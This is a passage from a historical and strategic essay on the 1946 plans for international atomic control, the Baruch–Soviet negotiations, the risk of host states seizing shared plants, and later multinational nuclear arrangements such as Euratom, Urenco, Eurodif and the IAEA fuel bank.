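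International custody makes such an attack easier to plan, because everyone knows where the plants are. Schelling's 2009 essay raised a related worry about proposals to keep warheads under international supervision, far from their missiles. The locations of inspected stores cannot be secret, and an enemy could disable the weapons by hitting the missiles, the warheads or the roads between them. Shares of output do not measure this exposure, because six small plants are harder to destroy than one large plant with the same output. A siting plan designed to withstand attack would therefore need to consider the number of sites as well as the kilograms produced.

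But A's plants are just as exposed, and B has about four months to bomb them before the first weapon is ready. Bombing may be a better response for B than a matching seizure because it could stop A without creating a second nuclear power, but B would have to start the fighting. Barnard and colleagues noted that the United States had historically been reluctant to start aggressive wars, although they were discussing surprise atomic attack rather than raids on seized plants.

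Even if Bollfrass is right that a few weapons would not let one country dominate the rest, a short lead could be enough for A's plan, because A only needs to damage a handful of plants.

### Whether other governments would act

Fourteen days is little time for a group of governments to decide whether to abandon an arms agreement. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms control debate paid too much attention to detecting violations and too little to what would happen afterwards. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) considered four possible consequences for the violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. The risk of detection deters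 a government only if it expects these consequences to outweigh its gains from the violation.

Iklé pursued the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Roberts (2001) sets out the argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions had some value, mostly against cautious violators, but would be hard to sustain. The injured country might decide that other policies mattered more than punishing a past violation, and the violator could exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

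A matching seizure is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, because it puts B roughly where it would have been without an agreement. He thought such measures deterred cheating poorly, and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gets ahead if nobody responds and is no worse off than its rivals if everyone does.

For atomic plants, this is too pessimistic for some states and roughly right for others. A government that felt safe while nobody had bombs loses something when every host has them, so the prospect of matching seizures gives it a reason to leave the plants alone. But a government that is losing a conventional war may prefer everyone to have bombs, because a bomb could save it even if its enemy also has one. The balance of sites cannot deter that government, because the better the balance works, the more certain it is that every host ends up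 with weapons.

Iklé preferred punitive measures, which would leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. The injured states would have to spend more on defence and accept a sharper arms competition, and show in advance that they were willing to do both. Equal siting makes such punishment harder because B cannot outproduce A from plants of the same size, so it would need allies or new plants to do more than match A.

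Roberts found that by 2001 governments had built many of the institutions missing when Iklé wrote, including standing bodies to handle complaints, and had given the United Nations Security Council a larger role. But arms control had also become more multilateral, so a violation might threaten only a few of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in whether North Korea complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in whether Iraq did. Governments also argued about American evidence of violations, in some cases perhaps because arguing was easier than imposing penalties.

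The seizure of an international plant should cause fewer arguments of this kind, since the expelled staff can describe what happened. But a careful host government could still make a seizure hard to recognize. It might announce a sabotage threat, send in troops, supposedly to protect the plant, and leave the foreign managers at their desks for a few weeks while it took over the vault.

In the model, each day that other governments hesitate adds a day to A's lead. With equal shares and no stocks, they have until day 121 to take over their own plants without facing a nuclear threat from A. After that, A has a weapon and can threaten any government that starts a takeover. If the vaults hold metal, A may have a weapon before the first diplomatic conference ends.

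An international military force might react sooner than a group of national governments. But Schelling called stopping a major country from rearming unilaterally the "knottiest strategic problem" such a force would face. He thought few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons against a country just because it had renounced the agreement and begun to rearm. Containing the country at its borders would not stop it from rearming unless it was vulnerable to blockade. The token guards in the 1946 plan could not have attempted any of this.

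### A restored balance or a race

Suppose the other hosts respond by taking over their own plants. In theory this restores the balance, with each of them about two weeks behind the first state. Whether they stop at seizing the plants depends on what each one fears from the others.

Schelling traced the danger of unwanted war to two features of armaments: an advantage to whoever moves first, and a mobilisation that governments cannot easily halt or reverse once it has begun. If one country seized plants and others responded by doing the same, the seizures could have both features.

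The model gives the size of the first advantage. If B suspects that A is about to seize its plants, B does 28 days better against A by acting first than by acting second, wherever the plants stand. Governments could reduce this difference by reacting faster, but to react within a day or two, B would need troops near its plants, technicians ready to replace the foreign staff, and orders already drafted. These would look to A like preparations for a seizure. Schelling expected the same problem in any disarmed world. He imagined a dozen countries running practice drills, with hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack.

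The other danger resembles the mobilisations of 1914. In a passage from Schelling reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Russia could mobilise fully, which would protect it against Germany but might provoke the Germans to mobilise too. It could instead mobilise only against Austria, which would not threaten Germany, but it could not convert this into full mobilisation later and would be exposed if Germany attacked. A third host, C, could face a similar choice after A seizes its plants. If C takes over its own plants as a precaution against A, it also becomes a possible nuclear power on B's border. If C waits, it may be behind both A and B.

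Schelling also explained that such a crisis is calmer when rivals have weapons that can survive an attack, because each can then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." New nuclear powers with one or two bombs, made in plants whose locations everyone knows, do not have such weapons. The most dangerous period would probably be around the time of the first weapons, when one state could still hope to stop the others permanently.

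Before then, long production times help a good deal. With shares of 20 per cent and no stocks, nobody has a bomb for about four months, so a government that spends a week negotiating loses only that week and may get the soldiers out of the plant. If the plants were sited the same way but every host had metal in its vaults, waiting a week could mean facing an armed rival. Small stocks and long conversion times therefore do more than siting to keep matching seizures from turning into a race, and large stocks in every host country would probably be worse than no stocks at all, even if they were balanced.

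Even a long interval would help little if the plants were seized during a war. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argued that in a major war, states able to build nuclear weapons would have a tremendous incentive to rearm first and use the bomb to stop the enemy from doing the same. This incentive would be much stronger than in the Second World War, when few people understood what such weapons could do. The warning from a seizure would also matter less, because the governments that received it would already be fighting.

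Schelling suggested one way for the hosts to stop short of fighting, though he said only that it "might, just might" work. They could agree to rearm together, each building the smallest arsenal that would deter the others, under the inspection arrangements that had verified disarmament. After matching seizures, this would be possible only if the hosts had kept the Authority's staff in the plants.

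## What did Baruch change, and why was no plan agreed?

The board left negotiators to decide which countries would get the dangerous plants and how other governments would respond if a host country seized the plants on its territory. On 18 March 1946, President Harry Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies who had advised presidents of both parties. Wu reports that the appointment was meant partly to reassure Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had stated in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

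Baruch resented the publication of the board's report because it threatened to make him a "messenger boy". He chose his own advisers, including the banker John Hancock and the mining engineer Searls. The members of the board and of Acheson's committee declined to continue serving under him, partly to remain free to object. On 14 June, Baruch presented the American proposals, soon known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the members of the Security Council and Canada.

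### What changed between March and June

Baruch's speech kept the Atomic Development Authority, its monopoly on explosives research and its licensing of safer work. He changed much of the rest.

| Matter | The board, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and runs the mines | The Authority has "dominion" over the materials; the form of control varies with the deposit |
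| Plants making fissile material | The Authority builds, owns and operates them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Siting | A strategic balance meant to survive a seizure | Dangerous work spread "throughout the world"; stocks not centralised |
| Seizure of a plant | A warning sign, with no set penalty | An international crime, with a penalty fixed in the treaty |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not discussed | No veto over punishment |
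| American bomb production | Stops at some later stage | Stops once controls work and punishments are in place |

The change to mining came largely from businessmen. One mining executive told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and struggle to manage so many nationalities. Hancock argued that a country whose mines yielded uranium as a by-product of something more important would never accept foreign ownership. A later American memorandum gave the Authority absolute ownership of all the uranium and thorium produced but left the mines in national hands, subject to controls.

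This weakened the board's "red light". A national uranium mine could now be lawful, so outsiders would again have to check whether all the ore reached the Authority. When Hancock said he would prefer more inspection and less ownership, Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of the most dangerous activities. The Authority's staff would run the plants either way, so the choice would matter little in normal times, but it could matter more if a government seized a plant. A government that held the title could describe the seizure as the recovery of its own property, and other governments looking for a reason to do nothing might accept that.

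Baruch's speech had two sentences on siting. He did not mention a balance between states or explain what dispersal was for, though elsewhere he took the danger of seizure seriously. He estimated that a state which seized a plant might produce a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The board had estimated that building enough weapons to influence a war would take a year or more. Baruch remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, so the two estimates were closer than they look. He also told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

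Baruch kept the board's general order of steps, with control first and American disarmament later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls the result a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up little and could abandon the process with little loss. This was partly the board's doing, since its transition plan had also begun with raw materials. But Baruch made the end of bomb production depend on an agreed system of punishment as well as on working controls. The State Department had been more flexible six months earlier. The plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 allowed the parties to start a new stage before finishing the previous one.

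### Punishment and the veto

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb-grade material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Any of the five could therefore veto its own punishment. Baruch proposed removing that veto in atomic cases.

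Baruch's argument was mainly about time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the commission. In private he estimated that the board's plan would give at most three months to a year of warning, and he expected technical progress to shorten that. Wu could not establish where the estimate came from. If governments spent those months arguing, or if the violator blocked a decision, they would know of the danger but not act on it. Baruch's advisers called the board's plan a warning device, as Acheson and Conant had, but they meant it as a criticism. Many American officials expected the violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and Moscow was already using its veto often.

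The board and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed sanctions when they met Baruch's team. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device. He and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible and that automatic punishment could not work under existing political conditions.

The group had considered what would follow a violation. One member imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to remove the Authority's staff from a plant that held denatured material. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. During that year the other nations would go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft would attack the atomic plant first.

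Both camps expected a serious violation to lead to war, but they disagreed about whether a treaty clause could make governments fight. If the Soviet Union seized the plants on its soil, the clause would let the Security Council vote for war without a Soviet veto. But the vote would not make any government willing to fight, and governments that were already willing might not need it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the veto clause was probably strategically worthless, because the only real sanction would be a threat of war.

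The American delegation itself suggested another route in its third memorandum. It cited Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of collective self-defence against armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define some preparations for atomic attack as an armed attack. States might then have been able to respond to a seizure even if the Security Council did not act.

It is also doubtful that the United States would have kept to the clause if other governments had used it against American interests. American officials had supported the veto when the Charter was drafted because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in 1948 that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force.

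Baruch's position still had some merit, because a government considering a seizure might be more cautious if others had promised in advance to act. Fred Iklé later made the lack of planned responses his main complaint about arms control. But the promise had to be believable, and Baruch obtained it only from Truman. Two of the three American service chiefs he consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable. Wu suggests that Baruch also had a personal motive. He had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, Byrnes had refused, and a strict system of punishment may have been a substitute.

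### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposed convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators, and the veto would stay. Two committees would then work out how to exchange scientific information and make sure that states complied.

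On this view, the bombs were the danger and one country had them. If other states submitted to controls while that country kept its bombs, they would be helping to preserve its lead. At talks among six governments, recorded in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), the Soviet delegate Tsarapkin argued that control was only a derivative of prohibition and that there was no reason for it without prohibition. The American delegate, John Hickerson, answered that even if no atomic weapons existed, countries would want controls in case somebody invented them. Alexander Cadogan, for Britain, thought that putting prohibition first might be good logic, but that experience showed the owners of such weapons would want protection before they gave them up.

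The Soviet proposal offered little of that protection. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check for new ones, and Soviet delegates recognised that a second agreement, on control, might never follow. A government that broke the ban would have been responsible for prosecuting itself. Nations would also have kept their own plants, so there would have been no seizure of international property to warn other countries.

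It was also unclear what would happen to the fissile material inside the bombs. In 1947 the Soviet delegation wanted the commission's recommendations to call for the "destruction" of weapons, but the delegates could not agree on what that word meant. The majority preferred "disposal", which meant dismantling the bombs and using their contents as fuel for peaceful work. The Americans argued that control of this fuel was the real issue, because a state that kept it could quickly make new bombs.

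Moscow changed its position somewhat, according to the historian David Holloway, whose *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on documents from Stalin's papers. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that the delegation's passive defence made it look opposed to any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

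In June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed a second convention, on control, that provided for periodic inspections of declared plants. The delegation opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country, and the majority thought its proposal almost ignored hidden plants. By 1949 Tsarapkin was asking for the ban and the controls to take effect at the same time. This was closer to the Western sequence than Gromyko's original three-month timetable, but Cadogan still wanted the controls shown to work before the ban took effect.

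### Three reports and a Soviet bomb

In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. The delegates turned to a committee of scientists, who reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason why effective control should be impossible. Most of their information came from American publications, and the Soviet member called it limited and incomplete.

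The commission based its first report largely on the American proposals. The UN Atomic Energy Commission (1946) recorded that the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft. On 31 December 1946, ten members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a rejection because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch and his staff then resigned.

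The Security Council returned the matter to the commission in March 1947. That September the commission adopted a second, much more detailed report, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, dated 17 May 1948 in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the commission admitted an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions.

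At the General Assembly's request, the Soviet Union met the commission's five other permanent members, four Western countries and China, on 9 August 1949 to look for a basis for agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb later that month. In November the General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

### Who would decide where the plants stood

The commission gave siting much more attention than Baruch had. In its second report, it returned to the board's reasoning and proposed distributing plants and stockpiles to "minimize the possibility that seizure could provide an aggressor with a military advantage". The rule covered facilities that used nuclear fuel as well as those that produced it.

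The members also agreed, at least among themselves, that the treaty rather than the international agency should set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, because the location of the plants affected world security. The agency would have to follow those principles, and would then agree with each country's government on a location inside that country. It would own the plants only as "a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly", and the treaty would closely limit its right to dispose of them.

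In August 1949 Cadogan circulated a summary of the majority's plan that covered the distribution of facilities in a single line. The treaty would contain a quota, or share, for each country, and governments would distribute production plants and other dangerous facilities accordingly. The summary contained no figures. The delegates would have had to agree on how many shares there were, whether to measure them by plants or by output, and what to do when the demand for power changed.

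Putting quotas in the treaty helped a state in the minority. The Soviet Union could refuse to sign until it was satisfied with its share, and a majority in the agency could not later move a plant from Ukraine to France. But governments would have to renegotiate the treaty whenever a new alliance or a more productive plant upset the balance.

Soviet officials still objected, and not only to where the plants would be. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in the internal life of states and arbitrary decisions by the control body. Fixing quotas by treaty did not answer this complaint, because the agency would still manage plants, allocate fuel and send inspectors through the country. Most of the influence over the agency would belong to the governments that usually outvoted the Soviet Union by ten to two. A quota meant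 to limit bomb material would also limit how much atomic electricity a country could generate, so foreigners would have a say in Soviet industrial planning.

The Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), a November instruction to the Soviet delegation, sets out the Soviet government's private view of quotas. It also comes from Stalin's papers and carries a handwritten note of approval. Delegates could discuss quotas in an exploratory way, mainly to find out what other governments wanted, but could not agree to them before a ban on atomic weapons. In the Soviet view, a quota without a ban made "no sense at all" because it did not affect military use, and it would give the Americans and British a reason to demand a control body that would certainly become their tool against the Soviet Union.

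The Digital Archive text also argues against the idea that quotas might help Moscow resist international ownership, which suggests that someone on the Soviet side had been attracted to quotas as a milder alternative. Somebody added by hand that the control body would become a Western tool while there was no ban and the "Anglo-Americans" had many bombs. Taken literally, this objection depends on the American arsenal, so it might have been weaker after disarmament. It could also have been a debating point, and nothing in the directive indicates that Moscow would have accepted foreign ownership under any conditions.

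The Soviet leaders had a strategic reason for concern even if the agency behaved impartially. In 1948 the Soviet Union could expect to be a lone host facing a bloc of allied hosts, so an equal share for each host country would have given it little protection. It would have needed half of world output to match the bloc, and Western governments were very unlikely to offer that much.

The six governments took up Cadogan's list on 16 August 1949 but did not get as far as bargaining over shares. Siting came under the list's first heading, the system of control. Tsarapkin wanted to merge that heading with the fourth, the prohibition of weapons, and to discuss prohibition first. The delegates spent much of the meeting on the order of topics before agreeing to begin with the fourth heading.

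### Why no plan was agreed

The United States was reluctant to give up the bomb early. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. By April the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, which made the country even more dependent on the bomb, a dependence Bush had pointed out. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who took part in early American arms control negotiations, thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked".

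This probably explains why the Americans never said when they would destroy their bombs. They promised to do so only when effective safeguards existed, and the majority's plan let the Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete. Soviet leaders would therefore have depended on a body with a Western majority to say when America should disarm. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of atomic bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

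A firm date might have answered the Soviet delegates' arguments without changing Stalin's mind. In August 1945, ten months before he heard Baruch's terms, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's memory is weaker evidence than a document from the time, and a government can negotiate seriously while building a weapon as insurance, as the Americans claimed to be doing. Still, Holloway cautions in his Wilson Center essay that the attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Of the explanations for the failure, the Soviet programme is the most likely to have been sufficient on its own.

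Soviet secrecy made the American position less flexible. Soviet nuclear research had resumed in 1944, but Byrnes told Baruch's team that he thought the Russians knew little about atomic energy. Conant had learned nothing about their work on a visit to Moscow, and the Americans took this as a sign that there was little to learn. Negotiators who expected a long monopoly could insist on their own terms. The Soviet leaders also wanted secrecy because their country was badly damaged, and they did not want foreign surveyors to show the Pentagon how weak it was. Washington regarded a uranium survey as a harmless first step, but the Soviet leaders would have started losing that secrecy on the first day.

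Domestic politics limited what American negotiators could offer. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke early in 1946, and support for international control was lower in opinion polls when the question mentioned bomb secrets. In July, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. When Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace publicly called for more cooperation with Moscow, Truman asked him to resign.

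The veto dispute probably mattered less than the time delegates spent on it suggests. It gave Gromyko a good public argument, since he could defend the Charter against an American attempt to change it. In Bechhoefer's view, it allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 the Soviet delegation suggested that the control body might decide some matters by majority vote, and the Americans did not explore the offer. Wu blames Baruch for this, although by her own account he had already resigned. But the parties were still divided over ownership, inspection and the timing of disarmament, and Baruch had inherited most of those differences from the board. The original plan would also have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet plants while the United States still had its bombs.

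Some historians have suggested that Moscow would have accepted more inspection if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, but Wu considers this impossible to prove or disprove. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it, and they date the end of any real American hope to the middle of 1946. The Department of Energy calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

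Governments never built the dispersed plants, so nobody learned whether a balance of plants among countries would have deterred a seizure. The talks failed before that, when the United States had all the large plants and all the bombs, and the Soviet Union had to decide whether to accept foreign control before the balance existed.

### The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the years 1943 to 1951. The first is that governments may take radical proposals seriously when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. This lesson is well supported. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have given an international body more power over national industry than any other arms proposal of the 1940s, yet within three months it became the basis of American policy. Fear of atomic war helped, as did the recent memory of a world war, the creation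 of other international institutions and a campaign by scientists.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find that people support plans for international control for different reasons, and that support from realists, who think mainly in terms of national power, may be crucial. Their clearest example is Byrnes, who had hoped that the bomb would help him negotiate with Moscow and turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that it did not. This kind of support can also disappear quickly.

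They also expect secrecy and public opinion to have a strong influence, and technical experts to shape policy while opponents call them politically naive. Hancock made a similar complaint about the board's scientists, saying they carried their "inelasticity" into international affairs. They also describe policymaking as mostly muddling through. Baruch's veto clause fits this description, since it reversed the previous year's American policy and the Senate committee took the opposite view two years later.

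The last two lessons are that agreeing on a workable system is difficult and that attempting cooperation is itself risky. Stalin would have exposed his uranium supplies before receiving anything in return, and the Americans feared losing their only counterweight to the Soviet army. The evidence that agreement is difficult in general is weaker, because it comes from one failed negotiation. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this and advise readers to learn more from how people reached decisions than from the outcome. They also had many more American sources than Soviet ones, so their account of muddle and mixed motives describes the American side better than the Soviet side.

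Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from the atomic case: private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country was doing. They also see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop adding to a state's power, whereas a state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more. If they are right, a government that broke an AI agreement first could have reason to keep racing long after its rivals had matched its first move.

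## What happened when states did share control of dangerous plants and materials?

Governments never created the Atomic Development Authority. When they founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it the narrower job of regulating and overseeing nuclear work (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Smaller groups of states did share plants and materials, usually to save money or secure a supply of fuel. None reproduced the 1946 plan, but several tried parts of it.

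| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952–2002 | Existing companies | The same companies | Six states at first |
| Euratom, since 1958 | The Community owns civil fissile material | Companies and national bodies | All member states |
| Urenco, since 1971 | British and Dutch governments, German companies | A multinational company | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands |
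| Eurodif, from the 1970s | Shareholders from five countries | France | France |
| Eurochemic, 1966–74 | Thirteen countries | A multinational staff | Belgium |
| IAEA fuel bank, stocked since 2019 | The IAEA | A Kazakh state company | Kazakhstan |
| Zaporizhzhia power station | Ukraine | Ukraine, until Russia captured it in 2022 | Ukraine |

### Coal, steel and Euratom's uranium

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling French and German coal and steel so that war between the two countries would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries. Its treaty did not change who owned the mines and mills. A supranational High Authority could fine companies. In a declared crisis it could also limit their output, but only if the member governments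 agreed. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, the High Authority asked for that agreement and the governments refused.

German managers ran the German mills, so a German government that wanted to rearm would have had no foreign staff to expel. Other countries would have had to notice the attempt from production figures or from companies ignoring the High Authority's orders. No member tried to rearm in defiance of the Community, but the Community was only part of the reason, because the members were also military allies and American troops were stationed in West Germany.

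Euratom, which the same six states founded in 1957, owns fissile material but has little control over it. Article 86 of its treaty gives the Community ownership of the civil fissile material in its member states, but Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. Material for defence is exempt, and France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty came into force.

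The European Commission can place a firm that breaks Euratom's safeguards rules under outside administration for up to four months, and it did this to a German fuel factory in 1990. But the Commission has to agree on the administrator with the government of the firm's country, so the procedure would be useless against that government.

When Britain left Euratom, the nuclear material on British soil stayed there, and the Community's ownership of it lapsed at the end of 2020. Britain already had nuclear weapons and left by agreement, so nobody had a reason to contest this. If a hostile government had kept the material, Euratom's ownership would have given the other members a legal complaint but no means of getting the material back.

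### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the heavier isotope from the lighter one. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005), a study by an independent expert group convened by the IAEA, examines the company. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set Urenco up mainly because developing centrifuges together was cheaper, though they also hoped that three governments watching one another would keep the technology from spreading. An enrichment plant in Germany was so sensitive at the time that the first German-owned capacity was located in the Netherlands, where an international team ran it.

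A joint committee of the three governments decides who may buy from Urenco, who may receive its technology and where major plants may be built. The company's managers make the commercial decisions. After a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany.

This division of labour would make it harder for a host to continue alone. The treaty lets a member leave on one year's notice, and the IAEA's expert group thought that a new national organisation could then take over the plant on that member's territory. The organisation would have trouble making new centrifuges, but it could keep the existing ones running. The group suggested that an arrangement like Urenco's could make a unilateral takeover "extremely difficult". That description applies better to expanding a seized plant over the long term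 than to operating it for the first few months.

The first few months matter because, by the expert group's estimate, an established enrichment plant could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in as little as a few months. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and one bomb takes about 5,000 of them starting from natural uranium. In 2005 Urenco's three plants could together perform six million a year, so by a rough calculation an average plant could do the work for one bomb in about a day. The host would first have to rearrange the equipment to reach high enrichment, which would take much longer than a day. If the plant started with uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent for power stations, about six-tenths of the work would already be done.

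No country hosting a Urenco plant has tried to seize it, but the company failed badly to keep its technology secret. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for a Dutch subcontractor, where he translated centrifuge documents and gained access to the plant at Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

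*An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) cites the theft as a warning about new joint plants. Multinational ownership may not have caused the leak, because a subcontractor to a purely Dutch programme could have employed Khan too. But joint ventures usually give more people from more countries a reason to see the designs. The theft also gave no public signal like the one the 1946 board expected from a seizure, because Urenco still had its plants, uranium and drawings.

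Urenco has since agreed to build plants abroad, including one in the United States, without giving the host country access to the sensitive technology. This reduces the risk of copying, though the host still has a working plant on its soil.

### Eurodif and Iran's missing fuel

Eurodif avoided sharing technology from the start. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for one large plant in southern France, and each was to receive enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. France ran the plant and kept the secret of the porous barriers that separated the isotopes.

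According to a 1977 American government document that Barzashka describes in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France held 28 per cent of Eurodif's shares, Italy 25 per cent, and Belgium and Spain 11 per cent each. A company owned jointly by France and Iran held the remaining quarter. Iran owned 40 per cent of that company, which entitled it to a tenth of the plant's output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned much of the Shah's nuclear programme and no longer wanted to pay for the fuel. According to Nephew and Clawson, Iran had put more than $1 billion into Eurodif and never received its 10 per cent share of the uranium, though the IAEA's expert group adds that Iran got back most of its initial investment. The two governments argued over the terms until 1991.

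Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Iran itself pulled out first, which weakens their case, but the company's structure does justify some concern. A shareholder without a plant on its own soil depends on the host country to deliver, and if the host refuses, the shareholder can only go to court.

The expert group considered Eurodif a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of weapons, because only the host learned how to enrich uranium. It also thought the model would appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and had little interest in the technology. Eurodif dealt with the danger of a takeover by putting the plant in a country that already had the bomb. France could have expelled every foreign shareholder without becoming a new nuclear power, so Eurodif's history is no evidence about whether custody restrains a host that has no weapons.

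### A plutonium store that failed and a uranium store that opened

Eurochemic, at Mol in Belgium, was the closest thing to one of the Atomic Development Authority's dangerous plants. Thirteen European countries owned it jointly, and its international staff extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel between 1966 and 1974. Larger national plants in France and Britain then made it uneconomic, and Belgium later took over the site by agreement. Eurochemic gave engineers from all its member countries experience of extracting plutonium, which helped their national programmes but also spread a sensitive skill.

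Governments were less willing to give up plutonium they already had. The IAEA's statute allows for plutonium to be stored under the agency's supervision, and a group of experts tried to design such a system from 1978 to 1982 but could not reach a consensus. The 2005 IAEA study attributes the failure of this and similar efforts mainly to disagreement over which non-proliferation commitments states should have to make before taking part. Countries that planned to use plutonium as fuel also worried that others might interrupt their supplies. Then the growth of nuclear power slowed, and the fear that plutonium would become widespread faded for a while.

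An earlier IAEA study, completed in 1977, had found regional fuel plants technically sound. It listed obstruction by the host country among the possible problems.

Interest in shared control revived after 2003. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the new debate largely to fear that more countries would acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants. One proposal was a bank of low-enriched uranium for countries whose suppliers had cut them off for political reasons. A country that could count on such a bank would have less need for its own enrichment plant.

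The expert group pointed out that if suppliers promised fuel from their own stocks, it would sit in the countries that customers trusted least. The IAEA instead bought its own uranium and placed it in Kazakhstan, which had no enrichment plant and had sent the last Soviet warheads on its territory back to Russia in 1995. The bank received its stock in late 2019 at the Ulba metallurgical works in the east of the country. The IAEA owns the uranium, and the Kazakh company that runs the works stores it.

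The bank holds about 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to just under 5 per cent. This contains more than 50 times the amount of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as a concern in low-enriched material. If Kazakhstan seized the bank, it would gain a great deal of potential bomb material, but it would have to build a secret enrichment plant or find a foreign one before it could use any of the uranium in a weapon. Denaturing gives other governments much time to respond only if the stock and the plant are separated in this way.

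The material is also stored as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, which is convenient for anyone who does have centrifuges. The expert group had noted that oxide powder would be safer, since a thief would have to convert it first, but that it keeps less well. The choice of site also made the IAEA dependent on Russia and China. Kazakhstan has no coast on the open sea, so the IAEA had to make transit agreements with both countries to get the uranium in or out.

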